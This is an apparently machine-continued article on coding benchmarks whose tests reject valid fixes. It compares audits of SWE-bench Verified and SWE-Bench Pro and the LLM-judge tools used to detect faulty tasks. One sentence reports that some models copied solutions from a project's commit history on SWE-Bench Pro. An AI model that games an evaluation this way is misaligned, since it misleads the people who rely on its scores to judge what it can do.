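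In the Django forum thread *Possible AuthenticationForm Max Length Regression in Django 2.1*, a developer described a website that limits usernames to six characters. The page had included `maxlength="6"`, which makes the browser stop accepting input after six characters, so visitors who started typing an email address by mistake soon noticed. A new version of Django had stopped including this attribute. Felisiak linked to the thread and reported the bug in *AuthenticationForm's username field doesn't set maxlength HTML attribute*.

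The test for django-11790 reads the `maxlength` setting from the form object in memory, before Django turns it into HTML, and compares it with the number 255. Aggarwal and Hu describe a patch that stores the string `'255'` instead. Django writes `maxlength="255"` into the page with either value, so browsers behave the same way. But in Python the number 255 doesn't equal the string `'255'`, so the patch fails the test.

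An engineer who looked for a precedent in the repository would have been more likely to fail. The username field is a specialized version of Django's `CharField`, which stores its own length limit as text. A patch that follows this precedent fails, as it does in django-16667.

In the ticket, the maintainers debated which part of the code should set the limit and whether the server should also check the length of submitted names. One of them remarked that the problem was far more complex than it first seemed. But the choice between a number and text made no difference to users, and the test would have worked just as well if it had accepted both.

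### A different code path

Django uses *lazy strings* on multilingual websites. A lazy string is a placeholder that Django turns into text only when needed, so that each visitor gets the right translation. In *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string*, Paroz reported a problem with `add`, a filter that web designers can use in page templates to join two pieces of text. If one piece is an ordinary string and the other is lazy, Python raises a `TypeError` and the filter returns an empty result.

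One way to fix this is to have the filter convert lazy strings to ordinary text before joining them. The maintainers made a broader change, adding support for the `+` operator to all lazy objects. Django's *Fixed #32208 -- Allowed adding lazy() objects*, the commit that closed the ticket, includes two tests of the filter, which check that `string` and a lazy `lazy` produce `stringlazy` and that two lazy strings also join correctly. Another test in the commit checks that lazy versions of the numbers 4 and 5 add up to 9.

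That last test doesn't use the filter, a template or any text. A patch inside the filter passes both filter tests, but when the last test tries to add the two lazy numbers, Python raises a `TypeError` before the test reaches its comparison with 9. Because of that one failure, the benchmark counts django-13794 as unresolved.

A good engineer might well have written the broader fix. The error message Paroz included names the placeholder class, which already supports the `%` operator, so adding `+` is a natural step. But Django uses lazy objects throughout, and an engineer who wanted to repair one filter could sensibly prefer a change that affects nothing else. Unlike the test in django-16667, this test accepts one of two solutions that a developer would readily consider.

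Tests of private helpers raise the same difficulty. A private helper is a function meant for use only inside one part of a program, and Python programmers usually start its name with an underscore. If a test calls a helper that already exists, the import works, and the result depends on where the agent fixed the bug. Aggarwal and Hu illustrate a related case with an invented report generator. Users see the bug when they call `Report.render()`, but the test checks what `Formatter.format_cell()` returns. A patch that corrects the value in `render()` gives users the right report but fails the test. An engineer can at least find an existing function like this in the repository and consider whether the fault lies there.

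### Extra scope

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` searches for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue behind sympy-18199 reports that it misses zero. For example, zero is a solution for `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ are both divisible by 17. When p is prime and divides a, zero is the only solution smaller than p. A patch can therefore satisfy the issue by returning zero whenever p divides a.

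The pull request resolved this issue and two others, and it extended the function to composite (non-prime) values of p, which is a much bigger job. If p is 8, for example, x³ is divisible by 8 when x is 0, 2, 4 or 6, so a function that returns only zero misses three solutions. The benchmark's description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

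An engineer couldn't have inferred the requirement just from reading the old function and noticing that it didn't handle composite numbers. Most software has known limitations, and a developer who receives a report about one wrong answer wouldn't normally take it as a request to remove them.

Reviewers can also easily miss this type of mistake. When a patch fails over the wording of an error message, anyone can see that the software works. But the patch for `nthroot_mod` lacks a feature that the reference fix provides, so a reviewer who compares the two will probably conclude that the patch is incomplete. The reviewer has to go back to the description to see that the patch is correct.

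Wang and colleagues found the same situation in sphinx-10614, a task from the documentation tool Sphinx. Its pull request also closed three issues, but the agent receives the text of only one. In other tasks, a developer added a feature that the issue didn't mention, or fixed another bug while working on the same code. Combining changes like this can save a project time, but it causes problems for a benchmark when a script pairs the whole pull request with a single issue.

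### Demands at odds with the issue

An agent can also fail because it followed the issue. Wang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Maintainers may change their minds about the expected behavior after the report, which leaves the agent with an outdated description. The pull request may also contain a mistake that its tests treat as correct. In sympy-13852, for instance, the reference fix solved the reported problem but caused random test failures that the developers had to repair later.

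Aggarwal and Hu found a direct conflict between the issue and the test in pylint-4661. Pylint used to save data in a folder called `.pylint.d` in the user's home directory. The issue is a request to follow the XDG specification, a convention for where Linux programs keep their files, and it lists `~/.local/share/` as the location for a program's data. The test instead requires Pylint's cache folder, which on Linux is normally `~/.cache/pylint`. A patch that uses `~/.local/share/pylint` therefore follows the issue but fails the test. None of the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard resolved the task.

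The maintainers' choice has some logic. The XDG specification has separate folders for permanent data and for caches, and the results of earlier Pylint runs arguably belong in a cache. An engineer who studied the specification might have reached that conclusion, but would have had to depart from the issue without being able to ask its author whether that was acceptable.

The conflict in django-12308 is milder. In *JSONField are not properly displayed in admin when they are readonly*, Gagaro reported a fault in Django's administration pages, where website owners view their stored data. The pages displayed values in JSON, a common text format, using Python's notation, such as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, which isn't valid JSON because of the single quotes. Gagaro suggested fixing this by calling an existing method named `prepare_value`.

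A patch that follows this suggestion displays ordinary values correctly. However, the test also uses a dictionary with a tuple as a key, and requires the page to display it in Python's notation. JSON permits only text keys, so the database could never have stored this dictionary as JSON. When `prepare_value` receives it, the function raises a `TypeError`, and the patch fails before the test can compare the output.

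Engineers who catch conversion errors out of habit might have passed by falling back on the old display. An agent can therefore follow Gagaro's suggestion and still pass the test if it guards against a value that should never occur. In pylint-4661, an agent can't satisfy both the issue and the test, because they require different paths and the setting holds only one.

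## How common are over-specified tests?

Estimates for SWE-bench Verified range from about 5% to 23% of tasks, and the main estimates for SWE-Bench Pro range from 27% to 35%. The auditors examined different tasks and counted different faults, so each percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was produced.

### Screening the original benchmark

The first large count came from the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024. OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from SWE-bench and had 93 developers screen them. The developers first had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labeled with particular care. They weren't necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know each one.

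The three developers assigned to each task separately scored its tests from 0 to 3 after reading the issue, the reference fix and the tests. OpenAI instructed them to ignore links and the discussion below the issue, and to explain each score in at least 100 characters.

A score of 2 or 3 from any one of the three developers counted as a serious fault. By that rule, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had unclear descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other major problems.

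Counting a task when any one of three reviewers objects makes 61.1% a high estimate. If the reviewers judge independently and object equally often, each needs to object to only 27% of the tasks for 61% to receive at least one objection (1 − 0.73³ ≈ 0.61). Real reviewers tend to agree about the worst tasks, so the typical reviewer probably objected to more than 27% but fewer than 61.1%. Using a much stricter standard, which requires all three reviewers to object to the tests and find the issue clear, Aggarwal and Hu collected 112 of the 1,699 tasks, or 6.6%.

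OpenAI said its filter was probably too strict. That did little harm, because OpenAI wanted to collect sound tasks, not measure how many were faulty. About 540 tasks passed. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. If Verified still contains an over-specified test, each of the three reviewers either missed it or considered it minor.

### What the screening missed

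Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in an Epoch AI report, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks are invalid. They started with the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved and examined 40 of them by hand, looking for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid, or 35%. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 tasks would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

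Brand and Denain wanted an upper bound, so they counted doubtful tasks as invalid. They included one where the issue reports a failure with negative hours and the tests also check negative minutes, although Aggarwal and Hu's scale treats closely related inputs as fair. They thought the figure could be closer to 5% with looser criteria or more allowance for what an expert in the project would know.

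In February 2026, OpenAI published a review of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the sample:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
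| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% rate applies only to these 138 tasks, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. OpenAI chose the 138 because o3 kept failing them. Faulty tasks tend to be overrepresented in such a sample, since a test that rejects correct patches is one reason a model fails. For the rate to hold across Verified, 215 of the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably would also have to be faulty.

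At least 16.4% of tasks in the whole benchmark are affected, by the standards of OpenAI's engineers. The true share may be higher because they didn't review the other 362 tasks, some of which may have tests that require an arbitrary detail that o3 happens to supply.

Two other groups covered all 500 tasks. Wang and colleagues compared each issue with its pull request, including the discussion, code review and commits, and labeled any mismatch between them. They found mismatches in 68 tasks, or 13.6%. Some tasks have more than one label:

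| Label | Tasks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defective pull request | 30 | The fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug |
| Scope creep | 22 | The pull request did more than the issue requested |
| Incomplete specification | 18 | Later discussion added to the requirements or changed them |
| Follow-up pull request | 3 | An earlier pull request had already done part of the work |
| Unspecified literal | 1 | The test requires exact text or an exact value that the issue doesn't give |

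Only some of these mismatches lead tests to reject correct fixes. A follow-up pull request, for instance, makes a task easier because the agent receives code that already contains part of the solution. Scope creep is the label closest to wide tests, and it covers 22 tasks, close to the 26 with wide tests in OpenAI's sample. The two groups used different methods and may not have identified the same tasks.

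Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate every task on their four-point scale, and flagged a task only if both models gave it a 3 or 4. They flagged 117 tasks (23%), of which 78 received a final score of 3 and 39 a final score of 4.

The models make mistakes, but a standard formula can correct for them:

corrected share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

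On tasks with known answers, the pair detected 89.3% of the over-specified ones and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the sound ones. Correcting for these errors gives a share of (23.4% − 4.3%) ÷ (89.3% − 4.3%), or about 22.5%, close to the uncorrected 23.4%. However, the false-flag rate comes from only 94 tasks. If it were really 10%, the top of its confidence interval, the corrected share would be 17%. The tasks with known answers were also clear cases, and nobody has measured the models' accuracy on borderline ones.

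Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the flagged tests and ran old patches against them. On 86 tasks, or 17% of Verified, at least one patch that had failed now passed. Such a patch may still be wrong in a way the loosened test no longer catches.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on each task's description, its tests and models' attempts at it. Those 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews.

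One review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests, read nearby code and look for patterns in the failed attempts. After several independent investigations of a task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision.

In the other, five experienced software engineers were trained on the types of fault and on difficult cases, and then examined each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference fix before reading the automated analysis, then recorded any fault and its severity. Disagreements and doubtful cases went to further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% lies between the two results.

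Both reviews sorted faults into four categories: overly strict (narrow) tests, underspecified prompts (wide tests), low-coverage (weak) tests, and misleading prompts, which point the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

Part of the 30% isn't due to over-specification, because low-coverage tests don't reject correct patches. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Excluding those tasks leaves roughly 180 in the engineers' review and 170 in the agents', or 25% and 23% of the benchmark. The two counts of unfair tasks are therefore closer than the headline figures. Neither review covers the 445 tasks that the filter did not select.

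When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro, it didn't name a replacement but called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models.

Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 258 of the same 731 tasks, or 35%. This figure is less certain than the one for SWE-bench Verified. No one has assembled a set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so the false-flag rate is unknown. The models also missed 22% of the known over-specified tasks from Pro, compared with 3% of those from SWE-bench, so the true share could be higher or lower. The known Pro tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired edition of the benchmark. Its creators revised 102 tasks that had drawn public complaints, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Those 75 alone are 10% of the public set.

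Smaller audits have found both tests that are too lenient and tests that reject correct fixes. The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported a check of 100 random tasks, with explanations by the AI model Claude. The author most often complained that tests were too lenient, but a correct patch would fail on at least one task. A programmer on the flipt project had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark's tests require the mistake. A commenter who had audited the full set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

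Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 random tasks from Pro and ran ten model configurations on each task three times. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that a language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. By the model's verdicts, Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. These are rates for patches, not tasks, and Datacurve had an obvious interest in the comparison.

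### Which tasks are most affected

Over-specified tests are much more common in difficult tasks. The developers who screened Verified estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, and Aggarwal and Hu compared these estimates with their flags:

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks in Verified | Flagged as over-specified |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 26 (13%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65 (25%) |
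| Over 1 hour | 45 | 26 (58%) |

This is probably because a bigger change involves more decisions, so its tests have more chances to require a particular choice where the issue allows several. The size of the changes may also help explain why Pro has a higher rate than Verified even though Pro's task descriptions include extra requirements. Pro's reference fixes are about three times as long as those in the original SWE-bench.

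Differences between projects are smaller. Among the seven projects with at least 20 tasks in Verified, the share of flagged tasks ranges from 20% for Django to 31% for SymPy, and their confidence intervals overlap. Pylint has the highest rate of any project with more than two tasks, but it has only ten tasks, five of which are flagged. In Pro, the rates range from 20% for the email service Tutanota to 46% for Teleport, a tool for secure access to servers.

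The type of fault varies more. Four of Pro's projects (Teleport, flipt, vuls and Navidrome) are written mainly in Go. In these, 71 of the 113 flagged tasks received a 4, which means the tests depend on how the author wrote the fix. In the other seven, only 44 of 145 did. Go's conventions probably contribute. A Go test file usually belongs to the same package as the code it tests, so it can call functions that code outside the package can't. If a patch lacks one of those functions, none of the package's tests compile.

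How common over-specified tests are also depends on how a benchmark's creators prepare the tasks. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, used a program to look for names and file paths that tests depend on but that an agent could neither read in the description nor infer. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of chains of dependent tasks, 25 of 98 milestones had a test that depended on such a name or path. Ding then checked four more benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks had the problem where the descriptions were release notes or language-model summaries, but almost none did where someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

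Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they applied their labels to two benchmarks whose creators had not rewritten the descriptions by hand. They found tests with unspecified literals in 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents, and in 3.0% of those in SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 0.2% in Verified. They credit the difference largely to human screening.

### Why the estimates differ

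| Audit | Tasks judged | What counted as a fault | Faulty tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 unsolved tasks | Unclear descriptions, restrictive tests | 14 | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| Wang and colleagues, Verified | All 500 | Mismatch between issue and pull request | 68 | 13.6% |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | Narrow tests, wide tests, other faults | 82 | At least 16.4% |
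| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | All 500 | Any test that a reasonable fix would fail | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | Strict or weak tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | All 731 | Any test that a reasonable fix would fail | 258 | 35% |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, examined 33 studies of how well tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. They did not pool the studies' rates because the studies started from different sets of patches and tasks, and some had deliberately chosen cases where problems were likely.

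The choice of tasks also has a large effect on the measured rate. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions resolved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions resolved. Wang and colleagues found mismatches in 14 of the 34 tasks that no agent on the leaderboard had solved, and in 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved. An audit of failed tasks will therefore produce a high percentage even if the benchmark as a whole is reasonably sound.

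Dividing by 500 removes much of this effect, but some disagreement remains. Brand and Denain found fault with 35% of the difficult tasks they read. At that rate, OpenAI's engineers would have reported 48 faulty tasks instead of 82. The two samples weren't identical, and OpenAI also had at least six people study each task. A larger group is more likely to think of a valid fix that the tests reject.

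The choice of threshold matters just as much. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, 39 Verified tasks (8%) received a 4 from both models, and 117 (23%) received at least a 3 from both. Another 87 received a 3 or 4 from only one model. The rule OpenAI used in 2024, under which a single objection was enough, would include those as well, for a total of 204 tasks (41%).

Auditors also differ over details that an agent could work out from the repository. OpenAI's investigators could read the repository, but Aggarwal and Hu's models could not. Wang and colleagues used a stricter standard, calling an issue incomplete only if a maintainer had asked the reporter for more information. They reasoned that a model can't be expected to understand a report that puzzles the project's own experts. An issue that the maintainers understood from long experience wouldn't count as incomplete under this standard, even if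 an outsider would have to guess.

The audits also count different faults. Brand and Denain included unclear descriptions, which don't always lead to wrong rejections, and OpenAI's figures for Pro include weak tests. Aggarwal and Hu's figures come closest to counting only over-specified tests, both narrow and wide.

### One unspecified literal or 117 flagged tasks

The widest gap is between Wang and colleagues, who found one unspecified literal in Verified, and Aggarwal and Hu, who flagged 117 tasks in the same benchmark. Much of it comes from the label, which covers a small part of what makes a test over-specified. Wang and colleagues built an automatic checker that applies the label only under three conditions:

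- The test requires a fixed value, such as a number or an error message.
- The reference fix introduces that value as a new constant.
- The value doesn't appear word for word in the issue.

Most of the requirements in the earlier examples fall outside this rule. The tests for pylint-4551 import a function by name, and a function isn't a value. In pylint-4661, the required folder comes from a library call, not from a constant in the fix. The test in django-13794 requires a new feature, support for adding lazy numbers. That might count as scope creep, but the checker uses that label only if the pull request's text explicitly mentions extra work, so it can miss tests that go beyond the issue without anyone saying so.

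Even under the narrow definition, a count of one looks too low. The string `0-0-0` in the test for django-16667 appears to meet all three conditions, but Wang and colleagues labeled only astropy-13033. They reviewed Verified while still working out their categories, which may explain the omission. For SWE-Gym, two annotators used finished definitions and structured questions, and they found 387 unspecified literals in 2,438 tasks. Screening of Verified must explain part of that difference, since OpenAI warned reviewers in its 2024 instructions about error messages that appear only in the reference fix.

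At the measured false-flag rate, about 16 of the 117 flags would be wrong, which leaves roughly 100. That total includes wide tests, so the fairer comparison is with the 23 tasks that Wang and colleagues labeled as scope creep or unspecified literals. OpenAI's engineers found 49 tasks with narrow tests in little more than a quarter of the benchmark, so the remaining gap isn't simply due to language models being harsher than people.

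### OpenAI's interest in the results

OpenAI sells coding models and competes on the benchmarks it has audited. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for giving up Verified, because a benchmark that models have seen in training can make rivals look better, especially open-source ones. OpenAI also had something to gain from Pro's retirement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

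The February audit has a related weakness, because OpenAI selected tasks that its own model, o3, had failed. The engineers never saw tests that o3 passed reliably, even if those tests unfairly rejected patches from other companies' models.

But other evidence makes it hard to dismiss the audits as self-serving. Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index in mid-June 2026, before OpenAI published its findings, because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history. The LessWrong post had criticized Pro months earlier, when OpenAI was still recommending it. Two university groups (Wang and colleagues, and Aggarwal and Hu) independently found that faulty tasks in Verified are concentrated among those that agents fail.

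OpenAI's exact counts are harder to check because it published the findings of both 2026 audits without labels for individual tasks. Ganhotra (2026) objects to this omission in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* and argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. OpenAI did release its reviewers' annotations in 2024, and Aggarwal and Hu later used them to measure how often their models were wrong. Without similar labels for 2026, outsiders can't tell how many of OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks are among the 117 that the models flagged.

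## Can over-specified tests be found automatically?

Checking a benchmark task by hand takes about an hour and costs about $100, according to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of automatic labeling. Researchers have therefore built several tools that use language models to find faulty tasks. The tool with the most direct evidence on over-specified tests catches most clear cases and raises few false alarms, but its accuracy on borderline cases is unknown.

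Weak tests are easier to find than over-specified ones. A researcher can deliberately break the reference fix and run the tests, and if the broken patch passes, the tests have a gap. Finding over-specified tests requires a correct patch that differs from the reference fix, and someone has to confirm that the patch is correct before its failure can show that the tests are too strict.

Audits that rely on running code may therefore find graders that are too lenient more easily than graders that are too strict. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating graders, also audits the official graders of six benchmarks and confirms suspected faults by running concrete solutions. Most of the confirmed faults made a grader too lenient. In 24 of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, the database check passed even if the agent did nothing. Lenient graders are easier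 to catch this way, but they may also be more common in those benchmarks.

### Two judges and one question

Without running any code, Aggarwal and Hu first ask two language models, which they call judges, whether every reasonable correct fix would pass a task's evaluation tests. Each judge sees what the agent sees, including the added requirements and interface descriptions in SWE-Bench Pro. It also sees the names of the evaluation tests and the test patch, but not the repository or the reference fix. They left out the reference fix because a judge that has read one solution might treat it as the only one.

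The instructions take the judge through five steps:

1. Identify what the specification says is wrong or missing, and whether it names a function or only describes a symptom.
2. List everything the tests require of a fix, such as the functions they call and the values, order, types and messages they check.
3. Sort the requirements into those the specification settles (with a quotation), those that convention or the existing code settles, and those left open.
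4. Where a requirement is open, come up with a sensible, working fix that breaks it, or explain why none exists.
5. Choose a score from 1 to 4.

In django-16667, for example, the issue doesn't specify what the date widget should return for an enormous year, but the test requires `0-0-0`. A judge can point out that the test would reject a fix that extends the widget's existing error handler. That one fix is enough for a score of 3 or 4.

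The fourth step makes a flag easier to check because the judge has to describe a specific fix that the tests would reject. The judge also returns the lines of test code responsible. A reviewer can then decide whether the fix is reasonable without analyzing the whole task again.

The two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, receive the same instructions. The lower of their two scores counts, so a flag requires both to agree.

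### Testing the judges on known cases

To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks whose correct label was already known. They assembled 344 from earlier human reviews and agents' results:

- **112 over-specified tasks from SWE-bench.** All three of OpenAI's reviewers in 2024 had found the issue clear and the tests likely to reject valid fixes.
- **75 over-specified tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.** These are the original versions of tasks that the creators of SWE-Bench Pro Verified later repaired because the tests were too narrow.
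- **157 sound tasks from SWE-bench Verified.** All three reviewers had found no problem with the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved the task. The agents' successful patches also had to differ from one another, since a test that accepts only one fix would look sound if every agent wrote that fix.

Aggarwal and Hu refined their instructions on 40% of the tasks, then froze the wording and ran the judges once on the remaining 206 tasks. They had decided in advance that the method should detect at least 70% of the over-specified tasks and flag at most 15% of the sound ones.

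| Judge | Over-specified SWE-bench tasks flagged | Over-specified Pro tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 65 of 67 (97%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| Claude alone | 65 of 67 (97%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | 4 of 94 (4%) |
| GPT alone | 65 of 67 (97%) | 40 of 45 (89%) | 17 of 94 (18%) |

The pair of judges detected 100 of the 112 over-specified tasks, or 89%. The rate was lower for Pro, probably because its descriptions give many names, function signatures and messages, so the judges consider more of the tests' requirements to be stated already.

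The pair flagged exactly the same tasks as Claude alone, so on this set the agreement rule removed GPT's false alarms but corrected none of Claude's mistakes. A second judge may matter more on less clear-cut tasks. The judges agreed on whether to flag 91% of these 206 tasks, but only 83% of all tasks in Verified.

### How much depends on the instructions

Aggarwal and Hu also varied the setup on the 138 tasks they had used for development:

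| Version | Over-specified tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Flags that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 61 of 75 (81%) | 2 of 63 (3%) | – |
| Full instructions, run again | 60 of 75 (80%) | 3 of 63 (5%) | 6 |
| Reference fix added | 65 of 75 (87%) | 3 of 63 (5%) | 5 |
| One-paragraph instructions | 54 of 75 (72%) | 4 of 63 (6%) | 9 |

The second run used identical instructions, yet the verdict changed on six tasks, so a difference of one or two tasks between versions could easily be due to chance.

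Showing the judges the reference fix made no measurable difference to their accuracy, but it made them agree more often. In SWE-bench, the arbitrary value or name usually appears in the test itself, which may be why the judges don't need the fix.

The one-paragraph version named the four scores without defining them and still met both targets, so the ability to spot over-specified tests seems to come mostly from the models rather than the detailed instructions. The full instructions helped mainly with Pro, where the two judges together flagged 22 of 30 over-specified tasks with them and 16 without. They also made the exact scores more stable. Each judge repeated its earlier score on about 90% of tasks when rerun with the full instructions, but on only about two-thirds when given the short version.

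### How many of the flags are right?

The share of flags that are right depends on how many tasks are over-specified as well as on the false-flag rate, so a false-flag rate of 4% doesn't mean that 96% of flags are right.

The pair flagged 23.4% of Verified, and correcting for its error rates leaves the estimated share of over-specified tasks at about 23%. Since the pair detects 89% of such tasks, the correct flags make up 0.89 × 0.23, or about 20% of the benchmark, and 87% of all flags. Among the 500 tasks, the expected numbers are roughly:

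| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-specified | 102 | 12 | 114 |
| Sound | 15 | 371 | 386 |
| Total | 117 | 383 | 500 |

The same judges' flags would be less reliable on a benchmark with fewer over-specified tasks. If only 5% of tasks were over-specified, about 54% of the flags would be right, because there would be many more sound tasks to flag by mistake. A higher false-flag rate also makes flags less reliable. If GPT had judged Verified alone, where its false-flag rate was 18%, about 61% of its flags would be right.

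The 87% figure is probably optimistic, because the tasks used to measure the error rates were unusually clear-cut. Human reviewers or repairers had identified the over-specified ones, and nearly every leading agent had solved the sound ones. The sound group therefore has no fair but very difficult tasks, so how often the judges wrongly flag such tasks is unknown. The judges flagged more than half of the Verified tasks that would take an engineer over an hour, and they may have flagged some of these because the tests were long and complicated, not because they were unfair.

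The sample is too small to rule out a false-flag rate of 10%, and at that rate only about 65% of the flags on Verified would be right. But the measured rate may also be too high, because the four flags counted as errors all identified real choices that the issue left open.

### What other tools look at

Other tools use more evidence than the two judges do, such as the repository or the maintainers' discussions, but most search for a wider range of faults.

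PAIChecker, a tool built by Wang and colleagues, finds mismatches between issues and pull requests in three phases. In the first, three AI agents examine different parts of a project's history. One reads the issue and its discussion for requirements that people added or changed later. Another compares the issue with the pull request to find extra work and literal values that the issue doesn't specify. The third searches GitHub for earlier or later pull requests on the same problem.

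In the second phase, a coordinator checks whether each agent's evidence supports its label. It can remove labels, but it can add only a general "other" label. A final agent compares the remaining labels with the code and can remove labels but not add them. In a task from mypy, a type checker for Python, the pull request was described as fixing four issues, which looked like extra work. The final agent found that all four issues described the same underlying bug and removed the label.

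Wang and colleagues tested PAIChecker on hand-labeled tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, PAIChecker correctly identified whether a task had any mismatch for 92% of the SWE-Gym tasks, compared with 74% for the same model given a single basic prompt. PAIChecker's best accuracy on SWE-bench Multilingual was also 92%, but a program that never reported a mismatch would have scored 76% there.

The PAIChecker label closest to a narrow test is "unspecified literals". On SWE-Gym, the tool's F1 score for that label was 90% with Gemini but 52% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, so the design doesn't make up for a weaker model. F1 combines the share of real cases a tool finds with the share of its flags that are right. PAIChecker's rules are also narrow, so it misses some unfair tests, such as those that require an unstated function name.

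*SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to imitate the ratings that OpenAI's reviewers gave in 2024. When rating tests, the model also reads the reference fix and a map of the repository. According to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), SPICE bases its labels on the consensus of several passes. Aggarwal and Hu report that on 110 tasks, SPICE matched the reviewers' majority rating for 87.3% of issue descriptions but only 68.5% of tests. Its test rating also puts narrow and broad tests on one scale, so it doesn't measure over-specification alone.

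SPICE and PAIChecker often flag different tasks. Of the 644 tasks that both examined, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, with 78 in common. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still share about 62 by chance (143 × 281 ÷ 644). Tools that define faults differently can each be fairly accurate for their own purpose and still flag very different tasks, so a tool's definition of a fault matters as much as its accuracy.

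*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* criticizes tools like SPICE for applying one fixed, general set of criteria to every task. Its alternative, ExLabel, has a language model label tasks that people have already reviewed, compare its labels with theirs, and write down general lessons. In django-15869, the issue asks for a warning when someone uses an outdated template filter, and the test requires the warning's exact wording. The model at first considered the test adequate, but recognized the problem once it had a lesson from earlier cases that tests shouldn't impose details the task doesn't require.

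ExLabel wrongly flagged 3.3% of clear descriptions but 15.1% of adequate tests. SPICE was also less accurate on tests, so tests may be harder to judge than descriptions. Both figures for tests cover more than over-specification. For example, an ExLabel flag can also mean that a test is too weak. ExLabel's evaluation also used only tasks on which all the human reviewers agreed, so it did not test borderline cases.

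### Letting the auditor investigate

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that audits benchmarks using an agent that can open files and run commands. In static mode, the agent examines the task description, the reference solution and the tests. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of other agents' attempts and the output of the tests, which can reveal problems that appear only when the code runs.

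The auditor reports a fault if most of five hypothetical competent developers would write solutions that the tests reject. This standard is looser than Aggarwal and Hu's, under which rejecting a single reasonable fix is enough to count as a fault. It would probably allow a test that requires a de-duplicated list to keep its original order, since most developers would keep that order anyway. The difference may partly explain why static mode found faults of any kind in only 57 of Verified's 500 tasks.

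The strongest check of the tool uses Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Its maintainers had proposed repairs without seeing the tool's findings, and Wang, Bianchi and colleagues identified 21 separate faults from those repairs. In trajectory mode, the tool found 14 of the faults exactly (67%) and another three in part, or 81% in total.

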